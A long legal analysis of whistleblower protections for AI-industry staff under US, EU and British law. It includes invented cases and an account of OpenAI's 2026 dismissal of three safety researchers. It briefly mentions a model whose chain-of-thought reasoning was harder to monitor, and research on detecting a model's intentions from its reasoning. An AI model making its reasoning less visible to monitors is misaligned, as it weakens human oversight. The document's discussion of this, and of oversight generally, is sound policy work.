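The bill protects only a "lawful act", and the federal trade-secret immunity covers only disclosures about suspected violations of law. If an evaluator sends an agency a secret test log about a danger that breaks no law, her company could argue that sending it was unlawful and that the bill therefore doesn't protect her. She could reply that the bill defines a poor response to danger as an "AI violation". Congress could settle this by extending the trade-secret immunity to every confidential report that the bill covers.

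### The bill's progress in Congress

Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee the same day. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists no later action. It lists seven sponsors, three Republicans and four Democrats. The House has a companion bill, H.R. 3460.

The June 2026 amendment to the defence bill offered a faster route because Congress passes a defence bill every year. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, but the original bill already covered paid contractors. Senators may not vote on an amendment that has been filed. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists many pages of amendments to the defence bill that senators submitted and the Senate set aside for possible later action.

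On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the version it had approved on 16 June and the one the House had passed on 22 July. The Grassley–Coons amendment was a proposal to change the Senate bill after the committee had approved it, so the amendment's protections could have reached the final text only through the House version or the negotiations. The House released its own text the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers still had differences to settle.

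None of the nine division titles in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) mentions AI, and the Senate committee's announcement does not mention whistleblowers. An AI whistleblower provision could still fit in the bill, which also has divisions on forests and water projects, but whether the protections survived is unconfirmed. Staff should assume they have no such protection until it appears in a law the president has signed.

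Congress could pass another bill before this one. The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, also has whistleblower provisions, which Sayidali and colleagues praise with more reservations than they do Grassley's bill. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, according to the news outlet Transformer. A regulator would give staff an obvious place to report risks, but it would help them only if Congress also barred employers from punishing them for using it. A federal law could also remove protection, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

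### Danger or illegality

Companies have a fair argument against Congress protecting reports of dangers that break no law. A manager can look up whether a release breaks a law, but two competent evaluators may disagree in good faith about whether it is dangerous. If every such disagreement could lead to a protected report, a company might lose control of confidential test results even when it had decided carefully, and courts would have to judge technical disputes that experts had not settled.

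The argument for also protecting reports of danger is that AI is changing faster than the law, so a rule that covered only reports of illegal conduct would fail to protect staff when their warnings were most useful. LawAI calls this protection the bill's most important feature. The uncertainty is also smaller than it looks, because federal agencies have managed under the same standard for decades. To keep secrets safe, LawAI suggests that Congress could limit the protection to reports made to a designated government office that can store them securely. That would be a reasonable compromise if the office had staff who could understand a test log, but without them it would do little to protect the public.

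The words "failure to appropriately respond" are harder to defend. They may be meant to let a company fix a problem before anyone reports it outside, which is a sensible aim. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object that no other federal whistleblower law has such a condition and that the bill does not define it. An employee would face two questions, whether there was a danger and whether the company's response was good enough, and the company could use almost any response as a defence. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words.

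They may overstate the burden a little, because an employee would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. A worse problem is that the bill, read literally, might leave an employee's first internal warning unprotected, even though that is the report companies most want staff to make. An evaluator who tells her manager about a danger on the day she finds it is reporting the danger, not a poor response, because nobody has had time to respond. Congress could instead follow New York's rule, which protects the first warning to a supervisor. The employee is generally expected to give that warning before going to an agency, so the employer still has a chance to act.

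Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover violations of state laws on AI, because California, New York, Colorado and Illinois have moved faster than Congress. Under the current wording, an engineer in Texas who reported that her employer had broken its published framework could not rely on the breach of SB 53. She would have to show a federal violation or a substantial danger. Gitau and colleagues admit that adding state laws would complicate a federal statute. Federal courts would have to interpret rules that state courts had barely considered, and companies would face federal claims about duties that Congress never imposed. But the court would need to decide only whether the employee reasonably believed that the company had broken the state law, and protecting staff outside California seems worth the added complication.

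### Contractors, unpaid testers and outside evaluators

The early draft of SB 53 would have protected contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, which LawAI considered close to ideal. The enacted version protects only employees. This matters because frontier developers rely on outsiders for some of their most thorough tests, and an outsider may be the first to see that a company has published only its better results.

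The federal bill would cover an independent contractor whom the developer pays. It would not protect an academic who tests a model without pay, since it defines an employer as someone who pays for work. A researcher at an independent evaluation organisation would be partly protected. Her own organisation could not fire her for reporting a danger in the developer's model, but the developer could cut off her access, because it is not her employer. The developer could also cut off the whole organisation's access, which gives the organisation a strong reason to keep its researchers quiet.

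Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system, or related safety information, under a written agreement. They have good precedents in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Senators Grassley and Patrick Leahy complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the act, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress extended the act to subsidiaries in 2010. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the act also protects employees of a listed company's contractors, though it left the exact limits for later cases.

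Developers have reason to worry about a definition this wide. A company might give thousands of customers early access to a model under a written agreement, and some of them might work for competitors. If each one could sue after losing access, the company might invite fewer testers, which would make everyone less safe. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking the terms of service can justify ending someone's access.

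A narrower rule would cover people, paid or not, who have access under a safety-testing agreement, and would forbid the developer to end that access because they made a report to an official. The developer could still remove someone who leaked weights or attacked other users' accounts, and could let an agreement expire on its normal date. Because a developer could use expiry to get rid of a critic, agreements that last for several releases would protect testers better than a new agreement for each model.

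### Three cases

The following cases are invented, and the table below gives the results against the AI developer under each law.

An evaluator in San Francisco works for an unlisted frontier developer that sells software to a federal agency. She finds that a new model can guide a novice through tampering with a hospital's infusion pumps, and she thinks an attack could kill a dozen patients. The company's framework does not cover such attacks, and its public statements are accurate. The head of safety decides to release the model anyway, and the evaluator writes confidentially to a member of Congress.

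An engineer in Los Angeles runs servers for a large, publicly traded AI developer with no federal contracts. The company's framework promises that outside biologists will test each new model before release. The company has announced that it followed its framework, but she sees from the access logs that nobody outside the company used the latest model. She reports this to the compliance officer, who does nothing, and then to the state attorney general.

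A researcher in Berkeley works for a nonprofit that tests models for the same listed developer under a written agreement, without payment. The developer publishes a summary that leaves out her worst results. She tells a senator, and the developer ends her access.

| Law | Evaluator | Engineer | Outside researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | No | Yes | No |
| SB 53's own protection | No | No | No |
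| New York law, if she worked there | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | No | Perhaps | Probably not |
| Federal contractor law | Perhaps | No | No |
| National Labor Relations Act | No | No | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced | Yes, if she reasonably thought the response inadequate | Perhaps | No |

SB 53 was written to protect people who do the evaluator's job, but it doesn't help her because a dozen deaths are too few and a person would be directing the attack. Her best hope under current law is the federal contractor law, which covers disclosures to members of Congress, though nobody seems to have tried it in a case like hers. Before writing to a legislator, she should ask a lawyer whether the release would break some law she hasn't considered, such as a ban on misleading the hospitals that buy the product. If she had reasonable grounds to think so, section 1102.5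 would protect her if she reported it to a government agency, though a letter to a single legislator might not count.

The engineer has the strongest case, even though the danger she reports may be smaller. She can point to a specific promise, a log that contradicts it and a statute that requires the company to keep that promise. Sarbanes-Oxley might also protect her report to the compliance officer if she reasonably believed that the announcement had defrauded investors. The federal bill would protect her only if the missing test amounted to a poor response to a specific danger, because breaking a California law is not enough. If she had gone to a newspaper instead of the attorney general, none of these laws would have protected that disclosure.

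The researcher may have seen a clear violation of SB 53, since a misleading summary of catastrophic risk is illegal, but the developer doesn't employ her. Sarbanes-Oxley is a weak alternative because her nonprofit might not count as the developer's contractor, and she has lost access to a model rather than a job. The amendment that Gitau and colleagues propose would protect her. Until Congress adopts something like it, her organisation should ask for a clause in each testing agreement that bars the developer from ending access over a confidential report to an official.

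## Using European and British protections

The Berkeley researcher who lost access to a model would have a much better claim if she worked in Berlin. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, protects volunteers, self-employed people and anyone who works for a contractor or supplier. It also treats cancelling a contract early as retaliation. But it applies only to reports about breaches of certain EU laws. Since 2 August 2026 these have included the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

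### How the Directive works

The Directive also protects former staff, shareholders, board members, and job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment. It covers colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation at work because of someone else's report, so a company could not lawfully punish a whistleblower by firing her husband from the same office.

She needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that the Directive covers it. A breach can be an unlawful act or one that defeats the purpose of a covered law. For example, a company might commit a breach by describing one large model as two smaller ones to keep each below the AI Act's computing threshold, even if it followed the law's wording. She can also report a breach that has not happened yet but is very likely to, such as a release planned for next week.

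In the EU, companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Ganz and Koch recommend these deadlines as a model. National authorities must also run channels with the same deadlines, but can take six months to give feedback in justified cases. An employee can go straight to an authority without telling her employer.

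She can also go public and keep her protection in any of these situations:

- She has reported to an authority, whether or not she told her employer first, and nobody took appropriate action before the deadline.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or probably achieve little, for instance because the authority is colluding with the company.

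An evaluator worried about a release two weeks away can't wait for an authority to miss its deadline, so they would probably have to argue that the danger is imminent to be protected for going public. Ganz and Koch describe protection for going public as unprecedented in the United States. That is roughly right for warnings about danger at private companies, although federal employees such as Teresa Chambers have had it.

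A report can include trade secrets if the reporter reasonably believes she has to disclose them to reveal the breach. She isn't liable for how she obtained them unless obtaining them was itself a crime. Contracts, including agreements to use private arbitration, can't waive or limit the Directive's protections. Governments must penalise people who knowingly report false information, which gives companies some protection.

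If the employee goes to court, she has to prove only that she made a report and that she suffered some harm, such as dismissal or a missed promotion. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had justified grounds. Suppose an evaluator loses her job five weeks after a report and the company blames a reorganisation. If the evidence for the two explanations is equally strong, she wins, whereas she would lose under the ordinary rule that the person suing must prove her case. Someone who reports anonymously will need to show that the report was hers, so it helps to keep the receipt.

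### Bringing the AI Act under the Directive

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* shows. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, seems not to have changed Article 87 or its August start date. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendments delay some duties, ease requirements for certain businesses and add bans.

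The delays still affect staff, because a company can't breach a duty that doesn't apply yet. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide, lists delays of 16 months for high-risk uses and 12 months for AI in certain regulated products. An engineer who thinks her company's hiring software fails the high-risk rules therefore can't report a breach of them until December 2027, though she may already be able to report a breach of data protection law. The Omnibus did not roll back the duties on general-purpose models, which matter most at frontier developers.

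An EU directive requires member states to write its rules into national law. All of them had done so by July 2025, according to Koivula and Koch's guide to the Directive for AI staff. Earlier that year, the EU's Court of Justice had fined five countries for being late, and Germany's fine was €34 million. Koivula and Koch also cite a 2024 European Commission review, which found that several countries needed to improve their protection against retaliation and the range of breaches their laws covered.

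National whistleblower laws may also omit the AI Act if they copy the Directive's list of covered laws. EU lawmakers added their rules on crypto-assets and digital markets to that list when they passed them, but did not do the same for the AI Act. Koivula and Koch reported that member states had yet to add the act to their whistleblower laws, and it is unclear how many have done so since.

This could matter in court, because an employee generally can't enforce a directive against a private company without a national law. She could reply that Article 87 is part of a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. That seems the better argument, but she should ask a lawyer in her own country before relying on it.

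### Dangers and people the Directive leaves out

The Directive does not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule. This gap is smaller for the most capable models, because the AI Act requires their developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Ignoring a serious danger may therefore itself be a breach. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that such a model has inadequate cybersecurity.

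They consider it unclear whether the protection extends to risks from models used only inside a company. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The AI Act might therefore not have protected an employee in Dublin who had warned about the tests behind the Hugging Face breach, because the model mainly responsible was a research model.

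Many people who train frontier models work in California. Koivula and Koch explain that the Directive covers people based in the EU on foreign contracts and people based elsewhere on EU contracts. An engineer in San Francisco with an American contract is in neither group. If she tells EU officials that her employer has broken the AI Act, California's general whistleblower statute probably won't protect her either, unless the same conduct broke an American law. Even then, a court might not count a foreign regulator as a government agency.

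### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes it as open to anyone with a professional connection to a provider of such a model, or of an AI system that the office supervises. An engineer in San Francisco could use it, but at her own risk. A separate tool takes complaints about AI systems.

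Whistleblowers can report anonymously in any EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets them follow their report's progress and answer officials' questions without giving their name. The office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it can handle the case, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It should then give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances.

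Until 2 August 2026, people who used the tool to report AI Act breaches had no automatic protection against retaliation. Someone who reported in the spring and lost her job in the autumn may still have none, because the Directive did not clearly cover her report at the time. Reports to EU bodies now qualify for protection on the same terms as reports to national authorities. But Koivula and Koch expect reports to national authorities to have the strongest protection, so a cautious employee could send the same report to both an EU body and a national authority.

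The Commission does not seem to have published figures on how many people have used the tool. The office's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is a small team to supervise a whole industry, but it could investigate some good tips. If each of ten tips took one person 30 working days to check, the unit would spend less than 4% of its working time that year on them.

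The AI Office can also use a tip without running its own tests. It sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An employee who names the missing test record makes it much easier for officials to request the right document.

### What the Code of Practice adds

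Developers can voluntarily follow the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed its safety chapter in 2025, while Meta refused to sign. Signatories commit to promoting a "healthy risk culture", and the Code gives seven examples of indicators of such a culture. One example is a yearly notice to workers about whistleblower protection, so the notice is a weaker commitment than a fixed duty.

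The other indicators include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and internal channels that staff use. A board could use them as a checklist.

Under one indicator, which goes further than the Directive, the company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks from its models, as long as the person has reasonable grounds to believe the information. The person does not have to allege a breach, so the indicator would cover an evaluator who reports a danger that is still legal. But she could not sue under the Code if the company fired her. The AI Office could ask the company to explain the dismissal, which might embarrass the company without getting her job back.

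The Code is more specific about who should manage risk. As one step toward meeting its commitment on responsibilities, a large signatory can assign an executive who does not run research or product development to monitor risk management. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret these commitments, focuses on the division of responsibilities because, according to the report, that area most needs clarification. It covers risk culture in less depth.

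### British law

British law protects workers who report a danger, even if no law has been broken. *Understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain*, a government-commissioned study, explains that the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added this protection to the Employment Rights Act 1996 and that workers can enforce it in an employment tribunal. Northern Ireland has its own law.

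A worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and that it shows one of the listed types of wrongdoing, according to *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons*, the official guidance. The list includes danger to anyone's health or safety, crimes, breaches of a legal obligation, environmental damage and attempts to conceal any of these. An evaluator who finds that a model helps novices make a poison would therefore not need to identify a law against releasing the model. British law covers fewer people than the Directive. It excludes most volunteers, and BDBF's *Government publishes outcome of whistleblowing law review highlighting areas for future reform* mentions job applicants as another excluded group.

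A worker can report to her employer or to a "prescribed person", whom the government has listed to receive reports on a particular subject. No body on the list seems to have general responsibility for AI. The Information Commissioner handles misuse of personal data, and the Health and Safety Executive handles dangers arising from work, though its inspectors have far more expertise in machinery than in language models. The AI Security Institute has the right expertise, but it is not a regulator and does not appear to be a prescribed person.

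The financial industry shows how staff benefit when they can report to a body with powers and relevant knowledge. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed 1,375 whistleblowing reports in the year to March 2026, and information from whistleblowers led to direct action 523 times, according to its *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* (2026). Some of those actions may have followed reports from earlier years, so the two numbers do not give a success rate.

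Disclosures to anyone else, such as a journalist or a foreign regulator, must meet stricter conditions. In most cases the worker must have told her employer or an official recipient first, or reasonably expect retaliation or a cover-up. She must also believe the information is substantially true, act reasonably in the circumstances, and not act for personal gain.

The British government is considering changes to its whistleblowing law. In February 2026 a minister acknowledged concerns that the law may not work as well as it should, in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector*. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026), a consultation open until 8 January 2027, seeks views on options for reform. It also proposes that the Serious Fraud Office pay rewards for reports of economic crime, wherever the reporter lives. The rewards might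 help someone who reports that an AI company deceived its investors, but not someone who reports a dangerous model.

The government-commissioned study had already collected ideas from people who use the system. Hill Dickinson's *Whistleblowing government backed research questions effectiveness of current whistleblowing framework* lists several, including making boards accountable for their company's arrangements and requiring official recipients to investigate. The study's *Appendices A to K understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing framework* include the most useful suggestion for AI staff, which is to add more official recipients for particular sectors. The government could then list a body for AI, provided it also gave that body some power over AI companies.

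### A London or Dublin employee and a Californian model

Suppose an evaluator works in London for the British subsidiary of a large frontier developer. The parent company trained its new model in San Francisco and is about to release it in Britain and the EU. In its published framework, the company promises that outside chemists will test every model before release. The evaluator sees from shared records that no outsider has tested this one. In her own tests, the model gave usable instructions for a nerve agent in 9 of 50 attempts. She tells her manager in San Francisco, who replies that the launch date will not change.

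British law protects that first report on two grounds. She has described a danger to health and safety and a breach of a legal obligation, because SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework. The obligation can arise under foreign law, and it does not matter where the company trained the model.

Her next step, reporting to a regulator abroad, is harder. The California attorney general can enforce SB 53 and the AI Office can enforce the AI Act, but neither is an official recipient under British law, so a report to either would have to meet the stricter conditions. She would have a good case, since she has already told her employer, the danger is grave and both bodies have the power to act. But she would learn whether a tribunal agreed only after she had lost her job. SB 53 itself probably would not protect her, because American state employment laws seldom cover people who work entirely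 abroad.

If she worked in Dublin and reasonably believed the company had breached the AI Act, she could report directly to the AI Office and would benefit from the presumption of retaliation. Irish law also protects reports of dangers to health or safety and breaches of foreign law. Ireland had no designated recipient for AI reports when Koivula and Koch wrote their guide, but its Protected Disclosures Commissioner accepts them.

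| Who receives her report | If she works in London | If she works in Dublin |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected | Protected |
| The AI Office | Protected if she meets the stricter conditions | Protected if she reasonably believes there is an AI Act breach |
| The California attorney general | Protected if she meets the stricter conditions | Probably protected only on terms like those for going public |
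| A journalist | Protected if she meets the stricter conditions, which would be harder | Protected only on the terms for going public |

The Dublin employee would lose much of this advantage if the company cancelled the release and used the model only inside its San Francisco office. The AI Act might no longer apply, in which case she would have to rely on the Irish rule about dangers to health or safety and report to the Commissioner instead of the AI Office. The London employee's position would hardly change.

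Her shares are vulnerable in either city because the American parent company usually grants them under its own plan, and the subsidiary that employs her may have no control over them. Before she reports anything outside the company, she should ask a local lawyer whether she could recover the shares' value from the subsidiary if the parent cancelled them.

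## Taking concerns to outside evaluators, lawmakers or the public

An employee who takes a concern outside her company has far more legal protection if she reports it to officials than if she tells anyone else. But a protected report achieves little if the recipient cannot understand it or has no power to act on it.

### Choosing a recipient

| Recipient | What they can do | Main risk for her | Speed |
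|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Advise her in confidence and pass on a report without naming her | Fees | Days |
| Support organisation | Find her a lawyer and help her hide her identity | A court may order staff who are not lawyers to reveal what she said | Days |
| Regulator | Demand documents, and fine or sue the company | May have no power over a danger that breaks no law | Weeks to months |
| Lawmaker | Question the company in public and propose a law | May publish what she sends | Weeks for a letter, often years for a law |
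| Outside evaluator | Judge technical evidence and publish a report | Dismissal for leaking | Weeks, if the company gives access |
| Press | Inform the public and embarrass the company | A leak inquiry, with little legal protection | Days to weeks |
| Open letter | Show how many colleagues agree | Her name becomes public if she signs it | Weeks to gather signatures |
| Public resignation | Draw attention to a general warning | Loses her job, unvested equity and access to new evidence | The same day |

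A lawyer is nearly always the best person for an employee to contact first. What she tells the lawyer to get legal advice is privileged, so a court will seldom make either of them reveal it. A support organisation such as AIWI can help her find a lawyer, but until she has one she should describe the problem only in general terms.

Regulators have the strongest powers, though they seldom act quickly. Nolan reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents and risks. That was around 1 October 2026, more than two months after the break-in at Hugging Face. A regulator can also act on a warning that contains no secrets. In 2025, former OpenAI employees signed an open letter about the company's plan to end its nonprofit's control. According to Fortune, they argued that the plan threatened OpenAI's charitable purpose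 and would strip the attorneys general of California and Delaware of their oversight. The next month, after talks with both offices, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would keep control. Other critics had made similar demands, so the decision can't be credited to the letter alone, but its signatories had appealed to officials with the legal power to block the plan.

Lawmakers can question companies quickly but can't always get answers. On 10 August 2026, Representative Greg Casar led dozens of members of Congress in writing to OpenAI and Anthropic about their security lapses. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, noted that only the Speaker of the House, the Republican Mike Johnson, could make the chief executives testify under oath. OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. Both companies gave some information but less than the letter demanded, according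 to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

An employee's inside knowledge would help a lawmaker ask better questions. A company can answer "How do you monitor your tests?" with generalities, but it can't answer "Did anyone warn executives in writing before the tests began?" that way. The employee should leave trade secrets out of a letter to a lawmaker if she can, because a member of Congress could reveal them in its proceedings and the Constitution would protect the member from being sued.

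Outside evaluators can understand test logs that most officials could not. But they have no power to stop a release, and because they rely on the company for access, they may hesitate to use a tip that the company would recognise. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days to investigate the Hugging Face breach, a period critics called too short. METR released its report in late August, more than a month after OpenAI discovered the breach.

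Going to the press gets results fastest when the story is easy to understand. For example, OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel departing employees' equity within a week of Vox's report. A flaw in a monitoring system is harder to explain without revealing confidential information, and a leak can also bring suspicion on colleagues who had nothing to do with it.

Suppose an employee learns of a serious flaw 14 days before a release. If a lawmaker's inquiry moved at the speed of the 2026 letters, a partial answer would arrive a week after the launch, and a regulator might take longer. Her best chance of delaying the release is the internal channel, or an outside evaluator already testing the model with the company's permission. Also writing to a regulator the same day could help, because a regulator can still force a fix after the launch.

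### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Employees can talk freely to an evaluator only if they know what the company allows them to say. One issue in OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026 was what the company allowed employees to tell evaluators.

All three worked on AI safety. Korbak had worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI, where he studied whether people can detect a model's intentions by reading its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering. He was also METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute and helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni, a founding member of the evaluation group Apollo Research, tested models for misaligned behaviour and took part in the Hugging Face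 investigation. He was also trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), a republished *Wall Street Journal* report, describes three safety researchers fired by OpenAI as fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and let outsiders examine them. On 1 September, the news site The Information published an article about the design of Astra, a new OpenAI model whose reasoning was harder to monitor. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI investigated the article as a possible leak. That month, its security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

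The team found chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, that were set to delete messages automatically. Constantin reports that all three had such chats, but Free Press Journal reports that only "some of them" did. OpenAI had let Redwood into the Hugging Face investigation, though nobody has said publicly whether the chats were about that investigation.

California generally forbids employers to ask for an employee's personal messages, except those the employer reasonably believes are relevant to a misconduct investigation. Whether OpenAI's requests met that test depends on what the company already knew, which is not public.

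The three gave their side in posts on X and in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, published on 8 October. Each recalled a different reason for the dismissal.

| Researcher | What they say OpenAI told them | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR in the wrong way | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had done wrong or when |
| Balesni | The company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety groups | He worked in coordination with executives and board members, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
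| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | The company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

Korbak said that OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source for The Information and said they did not know who was. They argued that the article had damaged their attempt to get companies to agree on limits for models that people can't monitor. They also mentioned a rumour that they had shared a board-level memo, and said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

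OpenAI replied the next day. It said a "thorough investigation" had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told NPR that they had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reported that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. Chan noted that OpenAI also told reporters the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out".

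OpenAI may have had good reasons for saying so little. Describing a leaked design would disclose it again, and detailed accusations against former staff could lead to a defamation suit. The company also had recent reason to worry about secrets because prosecutors had charged one of its former engineers with bugging an executive conference room. But these reasons don't explain why Korbak, who already knew what he had sent to METR, left without a written account of what he had done wrong.

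The public still doesn't know what information the three shared, if any, or which rules OpenAI believes they broke. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that some of the information in the investigation concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, while Free Press Journal referred to internal model designs. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. They presumably mean without permission, because Korbak's job was to help METR examine internal records. In his letter, Balesni acknowledges sharing edited materials, so part of the dispute may be about whether the edits removed enough.

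The deleted messages make this harder to settle, and may have included evidence that could have cleared the staff involved. People who work in security often use disappearing messages, and using them does not prove a leak. But OpenAI was facing lawsuits and official inquiries, which normally require a company to preserve relevant messages, so it had a legitimate reason to object if staff used such chats for work.

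Both accounts could be accurate but incomplete. The researchers might have broken a written rule that colleagues regularly broke, and OpenAI might have enforced it only against people it had come to distrust. Checking this would require comparing how OpenAI treated other staff who talked to the same outside groups.

OpenAI had faced this problem before, in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The company then had more than two years to write a clear rule on what staff could show to outsiders. Whether or not it wrote one, Korbak and colleagues say they could not tell what was allowed. They wrote that policies for the Hugging Face investigation were "being developed in real time".

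### The letter from twenty House Democrats

When the dismissals were first reported, Casar called them outrageous and said that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions to answer by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. Constantin reported that they also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

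The lawmakers also wanted OpenAI to promise that it would not fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and that it would keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. The first promise needs narrower wording, because "safety information" could include the details of an unfixed security flaw. A promise to protect reports to officials, and to any evaluator the company has given access, would be easier to keep.

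OpenAI does not seem to have published a reply. Missing the deadline carried no penalty, because the lawmakers were in the minority and could not issue a subpoena. Democrats won the House in November, so from January 2027 their committee chairs will be able to demand the investigation file. A committee could read it in private, which would address OpenAI's concern about repeating a leak in public.

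### Should the law protect sharing with private groups?

Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, declined to judge the dismissals without knowing what the researchers had shared. But he said he knew of no law that protected disclosures to private safety organisations, and he thought the law "probably shouldn't" protect them. The post that Nolan quoted did not include his reasons, but there are good ones. Anyone can set up a safety organisation, including a competitor or a foreign government. A private group may have weak security, and it has no official duty to act on what it learns. If the law protected every such disclosure, a company could not punish an employee who sent a valuable design to a friend at a small nonprofit.

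The opposing argument is that evaluators can't do their job without candid staff. Korbak and colleagues describe close work with outside experts as a safety mechanism in itself. An evaluator who receives only the documents a company selects may never learn of a better test that an engineer might mention early in a conversation. Turner, Scorah and Koch point out that Sam Altman had endorsed "employee-like access" for evaluators on 12 September, less than three weeks before the dismissals. They also note that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach only after Hugging Face had announced it, so they see little reason to trust a company to decide what outsiders learn.

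A compromise between these positions is possible because the strongest reasons on each side concern different recipients. Bullock's view is most persuasive for groups the company never chose, while the case for candour is strongest for evaluators it has already admitted under a confidentiality agreement. The law could protect honest answers to those evaluators without covering disclosures to the other groups. Financial auditing offers a partial precedent, since American law forbids a listed company's directors and officers from coercing or misleading its auditors in order to distort its accounts. The published terms of the White House Accord do not protect an employee who tells a signatory's external auditor something embarrassing.

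A company could still admit only evaluators it expected to be friendly. An employee who thought her company had done this would need to take her concern to a regulator instead, which would also give her better legal protection.

### A protocol for talking to evaluators

A company can clarify how staff may work with outside safety organisations without waiting for a law, and the rules could fit on two pages. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to do this, and a research leader at the company wrote in a memo that it "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. According to NPR, the research leader also wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The company does not appear to have published any new rules for such contact.

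The first page would list the information that staff can share.

| Information | Who may share it | With whom |
|---|---|---|
| Published results and policies | Any employee | Anyone |
| Test results, incident records and safety plans for an agreed project | Named contacts, and anyone the evaluator interviews | Named staff of the evaluator who have signed confidentiality terms |
| Model designs and training methods | Named contacts, with written approval for each item | Those of the evaluator's named staff who need it |
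| Model weights, passwords and customers' personal data | Nobody | Nobody, though an evaluator may test a model on the company's own systems |

The second page would set out the procedure.

1. The company names a contact and a deputy for each project, and the evaluator does the same. The evaluator chooses whom to interview, and managers do not attend.
2. Staff use a shared workspace that keeps every message. After a phone call or a chat at a conference, they add a two-line note within two working days. They do not use disappearing messages for the project.
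3. If a contact is unsure whether a topic is allowed, an approver outside the product team answers in writing within one working day. If the approver misses the deadline, the chief risk officer decides.
4. The company does not punish anyone for sharing something that the rules or an approver allowed at the time, even if it later changes its mind.
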